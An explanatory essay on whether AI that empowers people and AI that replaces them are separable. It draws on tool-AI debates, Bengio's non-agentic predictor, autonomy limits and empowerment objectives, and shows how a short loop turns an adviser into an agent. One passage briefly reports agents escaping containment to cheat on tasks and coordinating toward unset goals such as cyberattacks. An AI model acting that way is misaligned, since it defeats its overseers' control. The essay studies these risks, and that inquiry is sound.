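# Are human-empowering AI and human-replacing AI separate technologies?

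## What does it mean to ask whether empowering and replacing AI are separate technologies?

Most AI systems that people talk to today run on general models, which are large models trained on broad data that people can use for many tasks. Public debate tends to sort these systems into empowering AI, which makes people more capable, and replacing AI, which takes over what people used to do. Some researchers hope to steer development towards the empowering kind. Whether anyone can do that depends on whether these are two technologies that engineers could build separately or two uses of the same technology.

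A student with a history essay to write can set up a general model as a tutor that asks questions and gives hints, or ask the same model for a finished essay to hand in. The student can also give the whole job to an AI agent, which is a model running in a loop with tools, so that it takes many steps towards a goal without a human choosing each one. The agent opens the course website, reads the assignment, looks up sources, writes the essay and submits it. All three setups can use exactly the same model, so there is one technology here if we count models and three if we count products. Classifying the setups by their effect on the student is harder, because a tutor that hints too generously teaches little, while a student who compares the finished essay line by line with an earlier draft may learn a lot.

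### Amplifying and displacing agency

Agency is a person's or group's ability to form goals, make decisions and affect what happens. People exercise it outside work too, as when a retired patient chooses between two treatments or a town votes on its budget. Empowering AI, also called agency-amplifying AI, enables people to decide and do more than they could before. Replacing AI, or agency-displacing AI, takes over decisions or work so that people have a smaller part in them.

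Economists use a narrower pair of terms, automation and augmentation, to describe how machines affect tasks. In automation, a machine performs a task that a person used to perform. In augmentation, a machine makes a person more effective at a task they still perform, or opens new tasks to them. These terms don't correspond exactly to replacing and empowering, because automating a task can also empower people. A washing machine automates laundry, and most people would count the afternoon it frees up as a gain in agency.

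Two kinds of AI are separable at a given level to the extent that developers can advance one without advancing the other as much. Empowering and replacing AI could share nearly all their underlying technology and still be separable enough to matter to a funder.

### Where the contrast came from

*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces the contrast between empowering and replacing AI to two visions of computing from the 1950s and 1960s. The Dartmouth workshop of 1956, usually taken as the start of AI as a field, aimed to describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, so success would mean a machine that matches people.

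In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership instead. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. Licklider wanted this because he had logged his working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, through tasks such as finding information, converting figures and plotting graphs.

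In the same paper, Licklider also observed that any man-made system helps somebody, if only somebody outside it. But in some large computer-centred control systems, the human operators were left mainly with whatever the engineers had failed to automate. So whether a system empowers or replaces people depends on whose agency one has in mind. Licklider's log is an unintended example, since it records hours spent telling an assistant how to plot graphs. A computer that plots them frees the scientist but also takes over the assistant's work.

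Licklider also expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking eventually. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". On this view, computers that help people think are an early stage in the development of computers that think on their own.

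In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart (1962), the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, described the partnership in more detail. He imagined an architect working at a screen about three feet on a side, with a computer as "clerk". The architect sketches an excavation into a hillside, tries out walls and floors, and moves the whole building five feet. The clerk redraws the view each time and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, but the architect makes every choice. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their tools, language and methods, so his definition of augmentation combined understanding a problem faster, understanding it better, and reaching better solutions.

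### Better work and more capable people

AI can produce one of those gains without the others, and much of the confusion about empowering AI starts there. Baer, Waardenburg and Huysman (2025), in *What Is Augmented?*, reviewed the literature of five disciplines and found four things that researchers say AI augments: the body, cognition, work and performance. A system could improve work and performance without improving the user's cognition.

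In *What Is Being Augmented by AI*, the information scientist Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi (2026) distinguishes augmenting a process from augmenting a person. Process augmentation means that work gets done faster, more cheaply or to a higher standard. Human augmentation means "lasting growth in a person's knowledge, judgment, and ability to act". For example, someone who uses AI to proofread an email and accepts its corrections without understanding them sends a better email, but doesn't become a better writer. Someone who asks why a sentence changed, and considers whether the reason fits the reader, may learn something. Jarrahi accepts the quick fix for a routine message, but objects to treating the better email as proof of a better writer. Process performance and human ability can even move in opposite directions. In an experiment he cites, school students practised mathematics more successfully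 with an AI tool and then did worse in an exam without it.

Research on human-AI teams often measures how well the work gets done. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, uses "human augmentation" to mean that a person with AI outperforms a person alone. The pooled studies show such a gain but no synergy, meaning that the team did not on average beat whichever of the two was better alone. The gain was larger where the AI alone was stronger than the human alone. Augmentation in this sense is therefore not necessarily good for the worker, because a large gain can come from tasks that an employer could have the AI do without the person. Teams in which the human and the AI handled different sub-tasks did better on both measures.

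One way to test whether a tool builds lasting ability is to take it away. In Nautilus, the mathematical biologist David Krakauer distinguishes complementary tools, such as the abacus, from competitive ones, such as the mechanical calculator. Expert abacus users end up working with a mental model of the abacus. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, an institute for technology ethics, explains how the calculator differs: someone who has one can multiply 1,237 by 456 in moments but probably cannot without it, because the device hides the procedure. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, similarly distinguish mere tools, which deliver the right result, from enhancements, which change how the person functions. They use the broader term "intellectual augmentation" for both.

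Taking the tool away is a good test of a person's skill but too strict a test of their agency. A novelist is less able without a pen, and a country doctor without a car, but nobody concludes that pens and cars displace them. Engelbart's approach of treating the person and their tools as one unit is a better way to judge agency, as long as the person still makes the decisions. Unaided skill matters most when people need it to judge what the machine gives them, or when somebody else can withdraw the tool or change its terms. It also matters for the student with the essay, simply because the skill was the point of the assignment.

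### Why the answer matters

Beyond its effects on individual skill, AI that replaces people could weaken their influence over society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need them. People steer these systems explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them educated and productive, and one that relies on human soldiers and officials has to reckon with people who may refuse an order. The paper gives rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue, as an example of governments that depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them. If AI replaces human labour across most of these roles, the implicit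 pressure fades, and people lose some of their means of explicit influence. Competition encourages this replacement, since firms and states that keep humans in charge risk losing to those that do not. Loss of influence in one system also spreads to others. For example, companies can spend AI profits on lobbying, and a state that hands out AI income to its citizens gains leverage over them. People might stay rich while their influence shrinks or, in the worse outcome, be unable to secure even basic needs.

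This can happen even if every AI system does what its user asks. A tool could make each person who uses it more capable and still reduce people's collective bargaining power by making them less necessary as a whole. The argument rests on historical analogy and on a premise about how much work AI will take over, and both are open to doubt. Norway found oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive this kind of pressure. But if Kulveit and colleagues are even partly right, AI that keeps people necessary has value well beyond its benefit to individual users, and it matters whether anyone can build it separately from AI that replaces them.

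### Where a difference could lie

Empowering and replacing AI could differ at any of several levels. The deepest is the general model. A difference there would mean, for instance, that a model could explain the causes of the First World War to a student but could not write an essay about them. The next level is post-training, which follows the first broad phase of training and shapes how a model behaves towards users and tasks. Here a developer might reward a model for leaving choices to the student. The third level is the product, which is everything a company builds around the model, including its instructions, interface, tools, permissions and default settings. A study mode that holds back full answers belongs to this level. The fourth is use, meaning what the student does with the product. The last is the economy, where schools and employers decide whether they still want people who can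 write. Differences at every level may change over time, because a model that can only assist this year may be able to work alone next year.

People who disagree about empowering AI are often talking about different levels. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of its field, applies the word "augmentation" to the design of systems, to their deployment and use, and to whole societies. Elmqvist and colleagues focus mostly on systems built on top of general models, because training the largest models can cost more than a billion dollars and local communities can't take part. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026), a workshop whitepaper, focuses on the workflow: who holds authority over decisions, what happens after an error, and whether people still have a way to learn the job. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) describes organisations that at first leave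 people in control of the order of work, the judgment and the accountability, and later automate tasks and redesign the whole workflow. These changes don't require a different model at each stage.

The difference between empowering and replacing AI could also begin with training data. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), the economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software. Developers there have no public code to train on, so their coding agents produce only binaries, the files that computers run and that people can barely read. Unger and Narayanan think such agents would replace software engineers instead of amplifying them. That seems right for engineers, who could neither check the result nor build on it. A shopkeeper who has never read code would notice much less difference between these agents and ones that write readable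 code, so even here the effect depends partly on the user.

### Three tests

Three tests make "separate technologies" something that people can check, level by level.

The inspection test asks whether someone can tell if a system is empowering or replacing by examining it, without watching how people use it. A hearing aid passes, since anyone who takes it apart can see that it serves a wearer. The model behind the student's essay fails, because an engineer with full access to its files could not tell whether it would tutor or ghostwrite. The engineer could probably tell from the tutor's instructions and permissions, which are one level above the model.

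The advancement test is whether developers can improve one kind without improving the other as much. Two technologies can pass the inspection test and still fail this one. A tutor must recognise a weak argument and know what a stronger one would look like, and a ghostwriter needs much the same knowledge. Spillover is progress in replacing AI that results from work on empowering AI, and its size determines whether a plan to favour one over the other can work. Unger and Narayanan describe a case where spillover could go in either direction. Companies are collecting step-by-step records of how professionals work, mostly to automate that work. The two argue that the same records could help developers build agents that show their steps, so that people can work with them.

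The persistence test is whether the difference survives when other people modify the system or put it to another use. The social setting matters as much as the engineering. A school can give its pupils an AI tutor that never writes their essays, and that restriction may hold all year on school accounts, but pupils can still use a general-purpose chatbot on their phones.

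## Can the ability to help people be built without the ability to replace them?

In general models, the ability to help people mostly cannot be built without the ability to replace them. The abilities that make a model a good adviser also make it a good worker, and a short program can turn an adviser into an agent. Some systems are much harder to convert than others, so it helps to ask what stops people from converting a given system and how much money and effort converting it would take.

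### Shared abilities

A bookkeeper whose accounts won't balance might ask a model to explain how a refund should appear in the ledger, plan a search for the error, write a formula that finds duplicate payments, or check a correction. The answers are text, and they work the same way whether a person or a program uses them. The formula flags the same duplicates in either case, and a plan that a novice can follow is usually clear enough for an AI agent to follow too.

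Improving a model's ability to check people's work also improves what the model can do without them, even though checking leaves the work to the person and so seems the least threatening of these abilities. A program can use a good checker to select from the model's own attempts. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem only 5 per cent of the time but always recognises a correct solution. A program that collects 60 independent attempts and keeps one that passes will succeed with probability 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, and real checkers miss some of them, so the gain is smaller in practice.

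Some abilities matter more for helping people than for replacing them. A tutor has to work out what a pupil has misunderstood, and an adviser has to find out what a client wants. An agent that reconciles accounts overnight needs little of either ability. But a school that wanted to replace its human tutors would also look for better tutoring skills.

A model also needs to be more reliable to work alone than to give advice. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and can't repair its mistakes, will complete a 100-step task without error only about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. The bookkeeper can still get plenty of use out of the less reliable model by checking each step. So there is a range of ability in which a model helps people much more than it replaces them. This separation depends on the model's weaknesses,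 so it ends when developers fix them to help the bookkeeper.

### How an adviser becomes an agent

Suppose the payment page of a small online shop stops working. The owner describes the fault to a chat model and asks for the best next action. The model suggests looking at the error log, and the owner pastes the last 20 lines into the chat. The model identifies a piece of payment software that has updated itself and gives a command to restore the old version. The owner runs the command, reports the result and asks what to do next. After an hour of this the page works, but the owner has made few decisions other than to start, accept the model's suggestions and stop.

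A programmer can take over the owner's part with a few lines of code, shown here in simplified form:

```
history = goal
while not finished:
    action = model(history + "What is the best next action?")
    result = run(action)
    history = history + action + result
```

The model is the same before and after. The `run` step carries out the command the owner used to type, and the last line does the copying and pasting. Working agents also need features such as a list of permitted tools, limits on time and spending, and a way to shorten the history when it grows too long. Building these takes real engineering, but it costs very little compared with training a general model, and developers release much of the software as open source.

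The programmer could also make the program show the owner each command and wait for approval. The owner could then veto any command, and might learn something about how the site works. But anyone who can edit the program can remove this step by deleting a line of code.

### The debate over tool AI

The best-known plan for keeping advice apart from action dates from 2012, before today's general models. The charity evaluator GiveWell was considering whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, which wanted to work out how to give a future superhuman AI safe goals. Holden Karnofsky (2012), then GiveWell's co-executive director, thought the institute had overlooked a simpler option, which he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it.

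Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action would best maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives to it, while the agent carries the action out. He argued that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can instruct the software to report the result instead of acting on it. He believed this was true of nearly all existing software and expected advanced AI to work the same way.

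Karnofsky was concerned with safety, and reasoned that a program that only reports its results has no motive to trick anyone. But his scheme is a weak case for two separate technologies, because both need the same calculation, which is the hard part. He also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway in a race for power. He replied that anyone that reckless wouldn't use the institute's safety theory either. His remedy, security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, was again a barrier outside the technology.

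Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, questioned how much a tool would leave its user to decide. His *Tools versus agents* (2012) describes a very capable tool whose recommended plans look like a long series of commands, emails and grants to particular laboratories. Nobody could judge such a plan without relying on the tool's own summary, so Armstrong concluded that writing good summaries was nearly the whole problem. A commenter objected that this assumes an opaque system, and that engineers might build one whose reasoning people can follow. The objection is fair in principle, but people still can't read most of what happens inside a general model. A user who approves a plan without being able to assess it has little ability to decide, even though the decision is formally theirs.

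Other critics doubted that people would settle for tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gave one argument about economics and another about learning. The economic argument is partly that customers would rather be driven somewhere than get good directions and drive themselves. People also limit how fast a process can run. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up the rest can never make the whole more than 1/*h* times as fast. When a person takes half the time, even an instantaneous AI only doubles the speed. As the AI gets faster, the person's share of the total time grows, and so does the benefit of removing the person.

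Gwern's example is advanced chess, where people and computers play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players chose among moves the computer suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Gwern does not claim that competition makes full automation inevitable, since law and fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

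The argument about learning is that a system that can act should learn more from the same resources, because it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run, how long to compute and when to look something up. Gwern also argues that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always refrain from acting. This is true only if the agent has learned when to refrain, and it doesn't establish whether people should trust the agent's answers as much as a tool's.

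Judging by the agents of 2025 and 2026, Karnofsky was right that developers can separate calculation from execution. Anthropic, for instance, offers its Claude models both in a chat window and in Claude Code, a program launched in 2025 that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. But he was wrong to expect that tools would remain the default. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, date the marketing of agents as AI's next big advance to the end of 2024, and the leading companies have pursued them ever since, roughly as Gwern predicted on economic grounds.

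The evidence on learning is more mixed. General models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, without making any choices. Developers then improved them with reinforcement learning, a method Gwern associated with agents, which rewards a model for good results. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this method raised one model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. That model only wrote text, so a training method associated with agents had produced a better adviser. This counts against the two technologies being separate, because a developer who wants only a good tool now has reason to train it much like an agent.

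In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) questioned the assumption that advanced AI would take the form of a single rational agent with goals. He pictured a growing collection of AI services, each of which performs a bounded task. People could then have very capable AI without any one system that plans for the whole world. But Drexler expected these services to automate human tasks gradually, and perhaps completely. A hospital that buys separate services for reading scans, scheduling and billing may end up with far fewer staff, even though none of the services is an autonomous agent.

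Companies have since departed from Drexler's picture in one respect by building general models that can each translate, write software and answer legal questions. His picture better describes how AI agents work internally, since they often use specialised programs for the parts of a job that a general model does badly.

### Narrow scientific systems

Those specialised programs are the clearest case of separation. AlphaFold2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. It can't write an email or balance accounts, and no instruction or loop will make it do so. Turning it into a general worker would mean building a general model from scratch. Making its protein predictions more accurate also brings it no closer to doing a bookkeeper's job.

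But others have already built general models, and connecting one to a specialized tool takes little work. *Training scientific research agents* (White, 2025) describes the agents of FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. One of them, ProteinCrow, designs new proteins using tools that include AlphaFold2 and software that simulates how molecules move. A user can ask for 92 proteins that bind to a particular target, and the agent decides how to use the tools. Funders are now experimenting with systems that do even more of the research. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British government research agency ARIA, describes systems that generate hypotheses, run experiments in automated laboratories, process the results and start again. ARIA regards these as early efforts. Even so, a program that once only helped biologists can now also help agents that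 do some of the biologists' planning.

A narrow system doesn't necessarily empower people either. A driverless taxi can do only one job, and it replaces the driver who would have done it. But a narrow system can take over fewer kinds of work, and progress in one kind is kept from carrying over to others. A funder who wants to separate empowering AI from replacing AI can therefore achieve a good deal of that separation with narrow systems, but still has to ask whose work each system will reduce.

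### An honest predictor

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants general AI systems to be intelligent but have no goals, partly because of how agents have behaved. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had set, such as launching cyberattacks.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide an AI system's agency into intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the actions open to the system) and goal-directedness (a tendency to prefer some outcomes over others). They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would have plenty of intelligence, very few affordances and no goals. People would give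 it a question and a possible answer, and it would return the probability that the answer is true.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how developers might train such a predictor. They would first label most of the training text as a record of what somebody said. A web page claiming that the earth is flat then counts as evidence about its writer, and the system has to work out separately how likely the claim is to be true. Training aims to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities a perfect reasoner would reach by combining the data with suitable starting beliefs. Training never uses information about what happened after somebody acted on a prediction, because the system could then learn to give answers that bring about some outcome rather than simply the most accurate ones.

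The paper includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, this training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor. The main assumptions are that dangerous predictors are rare among possible predictors, since serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that nothing in the training favours dangerous ones. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and the labelling step has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. The case is mainly theoretical for now, but LawZero (2026), the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, announced in July that NVIDIA was donating computing resources to train and test its core components at scale.

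Even if the theory is right, people could convert the predictor into an agent. A program would list some possible actions, ask how likely each is to achieve a goal, carry out the best one, add the result to the next question and repeat. If Q is the predictor's estimate, the choice at each step is:

best action = the action *a* with the highest Q(goal achieved | situation, *a*)

With 20 candidate actions at each step, a 50-step task takes 1,000 questions, and an ordinary language model could supply the candidates. The 2025 paper describes this danger and gives a similar example, in which a user repeatedly asks what an agent would do and then uses outside software to carry out the answers.

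LawZero now plans to carry out a version of this conversion. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that people want agents and are building them, and that an honest predictor could supply an agent's judgment. LawZero aims to keep the safety guarantees. If developers trained an agent separately and used the predictor only to check its actions, a clever agent might find situations where the predictor is wrong. So the predictor would also estimate how far to trust its own answers, and the system could reject questions that the predictor can't answer reliably. Whether or not this works, the plan fits Gwern's economic argument, since even the leading advocate of non-agentic AI now expects to have to offer an agent.

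Most obstacles to unwanted conversion are outside the trained predictor. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting access. Members of the public could ask only about facts, not about what an agent would do, and a second copy of the system would block questions whose answers might cause serious harm. These barriers might stop an ordinary user but would do little against the system's owner or a thief with a copy, for whom conversion would take about as much work as writing the loop.

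The separation the project aims for, between AI that has hidden goals and AI that has none, is also different from the one at issue here. Even if the project succeeded, an honest predictor could still take over the work of a credit analyst or a weather forecaster. Wiblin (2026), introducing the interview, reports critics' worries that the design would prove less sound in practice and that it could arrive too late to matter because keeping up with the leading companies costs so much.

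### Limits on autonomy

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, would limit which properties developers combine rather than change the models' training goals. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with only one or two of these could still do a great deal. A general and intelligent system with little autonomy could advise people on almost anything, and an autonomous and intelligent system with a narrow range could drive a car. Aguirre would enforce the limit by law, with caps on computing power and strict liability for developers who combine all three.

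Some missing properties are much harder to add than others. Making a driving system general would mean training a general model, and making a weak general agent intelligent would take a bigger or better training run. But adding autonomy to an intelligent general model takes only the loop that replaced the shop owner. So the permitted combination that looks most like empowering AI is also the one people could most easily convert into what Aguirre wants to prohibit. Unless the model itself were trained to protect people's control, preventing that conversion would depend almost entirely on the law.

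Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face define five levels of autonomy according to how much of a program's behaviour the model determines.

| Level | What the model determines | What people determine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything the program does |
| Router | Which of several paths to take | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | What kind of job the program does |
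| Multi-step agent | What to do, when, how, and whether to continue | Which functions are available |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code that it writes and runs | The original request |

All five levels can use the same model. In Mitchell and colleagues' examples, the code for each level is only a line or two long. A programmer can turn a single tool call into a multi-step agent by putting it inside a loop. The only barrier is permissions. Whoever controls the program can change them with almost no effort, although a customer who uses it through a company's website may not be able to.

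"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that the risks to people grow as they give up control, and it favors systems that leave some control with a human. But its analysis of a value it calls assistiveness shows how hard it is to keep the help and remove the replacement, because both the benefit and the risk increase with autonomy. A more autonomous system can do more for its user with less guidance, such as guiding a blind person through busy staircases. Under the same heading, the paper lists the loss of jobs when employers use agents instead of staff.

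### The comparison with uranium

Engineers and governments have dealt before with dual-use technology, which serves both a wanted and an unwanted purpose. Uranium enrichment is an example, because the same centrifuges can produce fuel for power reactors and material for weapons. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and a weapon typically needs about 90 per cent.

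Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. For masses *P* of product, *W* of waste and *F* of raw material, with uranium-235 fractions *p*, *w* and *f*, the formula is:

work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Making a kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units of enrichment work, if the waste retains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. About 147 of those units, or 76 per cent, are needed to reach 4.5 per cent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel. Reaching 20 per cent takes about 92 per cent of the work. The early stages take so much work because they remove most of the unwanted atoms. Natural uranium has about 140 heavier atoms for every atom of uranium-235, and reactor fuel has about 21.

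So enrichment does badly on the advancement test, since a country that makes reactor fuel has already done roughly three quarters of the work of enriching that uranium for a bomb. It does much better on inspection, because limits on enrichment can be set and checked. The International Atomic Energy Agency classes uranium at 20 per cent or above as highly enriched, and under the 2015 nuclear deal Iran agreed to go no higher than 3.67 per cent. Inspectors can check such limits by wiping surfaces inside a plant and analysing the dust. Samples from Iran's Fordow plant in January 2023 contained particles at 83.7 per cent, when Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60 per cent. Going from reactor fuel to bomb material also takes time and equipment, which gives other countries a chance to notice and respond.

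In BNN Bloomberg's *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), Bengio calls for guardrails on AI similar to nuclear arms controls. Controls on human-replacing AI would need something to measure, as nuclear inspectors measure uranium enrichment. The most developed candidate is the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and Aguirre proposes a cap at 10^27. Training computation is a rough guide to how capable a model is, but it can't be used to tell an adviser from an agent. A cap on it is therefore more like a limit on how much uranium a country may own than on how far the country may enrich it. The thresholds also go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

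A closer equivalent to enrichment would be the number of steps a system takes without a human decision. A company that runs a model on its own servers could count them, and a regulator could in principle inspect the records. But a user could write a script that clicks "approve" every time, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home keeps no records that an inspector could see. A long run may also be entirely in the user's service, as when an agent searches 200 papers and reports to a scientist, who decides what to do. The count could help a regulator find heavily automated services, but it couldn't show whether people had lost agency. There is also no equivalent of the last quarter of the enrichment work, because a developer can switch an existing model from advice to action in an afternoon.

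### Are artifacts neutral?

If the same model can help or replace people, the model itself may be neutral, and which of the two it does may depend entirely on the user. Philosophers disagree about whether any technology is neutral in this way. Joseph Pitt, in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014), argues that artifacts don't contain values, and that people act on their own values when they design and use things. He asks anyone who disagrees to show where the value is in a blueprint. The argument applies readily to the weights of a general model, the billions of numbers that determine its output, because none of them stands for a decision to replace anybody.

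Langdon Winner takes the opposite view in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). One of his examples is a mechanical tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed in the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 by 1973, and the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Winner argues that the machine suited one way of organising agriculture much better than others, not that anyone plotted against small farmers. He makes the stronger claim that a few technologies, such as the atom bomb, practically require a strict chain of command.

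Pitt could point out that growers, buyers and the university made all the decisions, but the harvester's size and price affected those decisions. Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers take a middle view in *Artefacts Without Agency* (2009), arguing that an artifact changes which actions are open to people and how attractive each one is. A smaller, cheaper harvester would have made mechanisation attractive to more farms, without having any values or intentions of its own.

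This middle view fits AI best because it allows for different answers in different cases. AlphaFold2 makes one scientific task far easier and leaves most other jobs unchanged. A general model makes it easier both to get advice on a job and to hand the job over, so Pitt is close to right about the model on its own. An approval step makes it somewhat easier to stay in charge, but only slightly if the user can turn it off with a click. Leaving out the ability to run commands has a stronger effect, because the user would have to find or write the missing loop, and most people who want help with a payment page won't bother.

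## Can a model be trained to increase people's control instead of completing their tasks?

Developers can train a model to leave more decisions to people, at least in small experiments. Researchers have trained coding assistants that stop when the programmer has a choice to make, and writing assistants that ask what the user wants before drafting. But this training mainly changes a model's tendencies, not its abilities, so whoever controls the model can reverse it. It's also hard to put "people's control" into a formula. Under the best-known attempt, a machine that does everything on command scores highest.

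### What ordinary training rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training for chat models, people compare several answers to a request, and developers train the model to write the kind they prefer. For code and mathematics, developers often reward answers that pass tests or match a known solution. In both cases, the answer is scored, but what the user decides or understands afterwards is not.

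*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what this leads to. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes one immediately and adds steps the user never asked for, such as converting everything to lower case. The alternative is to ask first which settings the user wants. An automated judge that rated only the immediate reply preferred the finished function, which looked more complete. A test of correctness gave both replies zero, because the function was wrong and a question isn't a solution. The paper calls models that answer straight away "passive", although they make more of the decisions than models that ask. On a set of ambiguous questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o asked for clarification only 15 per cent of the time.

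Programmers have a similar complaint. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests a large block of code, which the programmer accepts and then has to repair because of one wrong assumption. Developers can reward a model for asking a good question or stopping at the right time, but a finished answer is easy to score immediately, while the value of a question only appears later.

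### Influence in bits

An empowerment objective is a training goal that rewards an assistant for increasing how much a person's actions can influence the future. The measure behind it comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who in 2005 treated the world as a communication channel, with actions going in at one end and later states coming out at the other. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, applied it to assistants. For a person in state *s* who takes a sequence of actions *A* and ends up in state *S*, the formula is:

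empowerment(s) = max over p(A | s) of I(A; S | s), where I(A; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)

*H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before learning what the person does, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference, called mutual information, measures how much the outcome depends on the person's actions. The maximum is the largest difference that any way of choosing actions can give. If each action has only one possible result, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach.

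Suppose a person stands in a one-cell room in the middle of a grid and has time for one move. The room has a door in each wall, and an assistant controls the doors.

| Open doors | Where the person can end up | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 place (the room) | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
| East | 2 places | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| East, north and south | 4 places | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| All four, but the west door is too narrow for the person | 4 places | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |

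Du and colleagues use a similar example to show that opening every door isn't always useful, because one door may be too small and two others may lead to the same place. The assistant doesn't need to know where the person wants to go.

The formula also distinguishes being able to choose an outcome from merely experiencing it. If a moving floor carried the person to one of the four places at random, all four would be reachable, but the person's influence would be 0 bits because their actions made no difference. A robot that carries the person to whichever place they name gives them the full 2 bits, as the open doors do. Du and colleagues wanted an assistant that clears a path and lets the person walk, but the formula gives the same score to one that carries them. It measures people's control over results, not their share of the work. The owner of an automated factory that obeyed every order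 would score very well, and the calculation would leave out the factory's former workers unless someone measured their influence too.

### From grids to a lunar lander

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a simulated person boxed in by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. The usual approach is to guess the person's goal from their movements and help them reach it. With the person trapped in the centre of the grid, this worked every time when the assistant chose between two possible goals, one of which was right. When the true goal was missing from its list, the success rate fell to 55 per cent, because the assistant sometimes put a block on the spot the person wanted to reach. An assistant that maximised the person's influence succeeded in all 100 trials, though the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the assistant guessed from a list that included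 the true goal.

They then recruited 20 people to play a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft and an AI copilot can override the controls. Calculating influence exactly would have been too slow, so they estimated it from how widely the craft's final position varied across ten random continuations. They added the estimate to the ordinary reward:

reward = reward for landing + *c* × estimated influence

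With *c* set to 0.001, players landed 33 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent when the copilot had trained on the landing reward alone. The better copilot mostly kept the craft steady while the player steered. Players also rated their control higher, at 4.7 out of 7 instead of 3.6, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. When the researchers made *c* too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. This fits the formula, since the craft can still go almost anywhere until it lands. The influence term doesn't reward using an option, which is usually why people want options.

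Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the measure easier to learn from data. They replaced the person's greatest possible influence with the influence of the person's actual behaviour, which they called effective empowerment:

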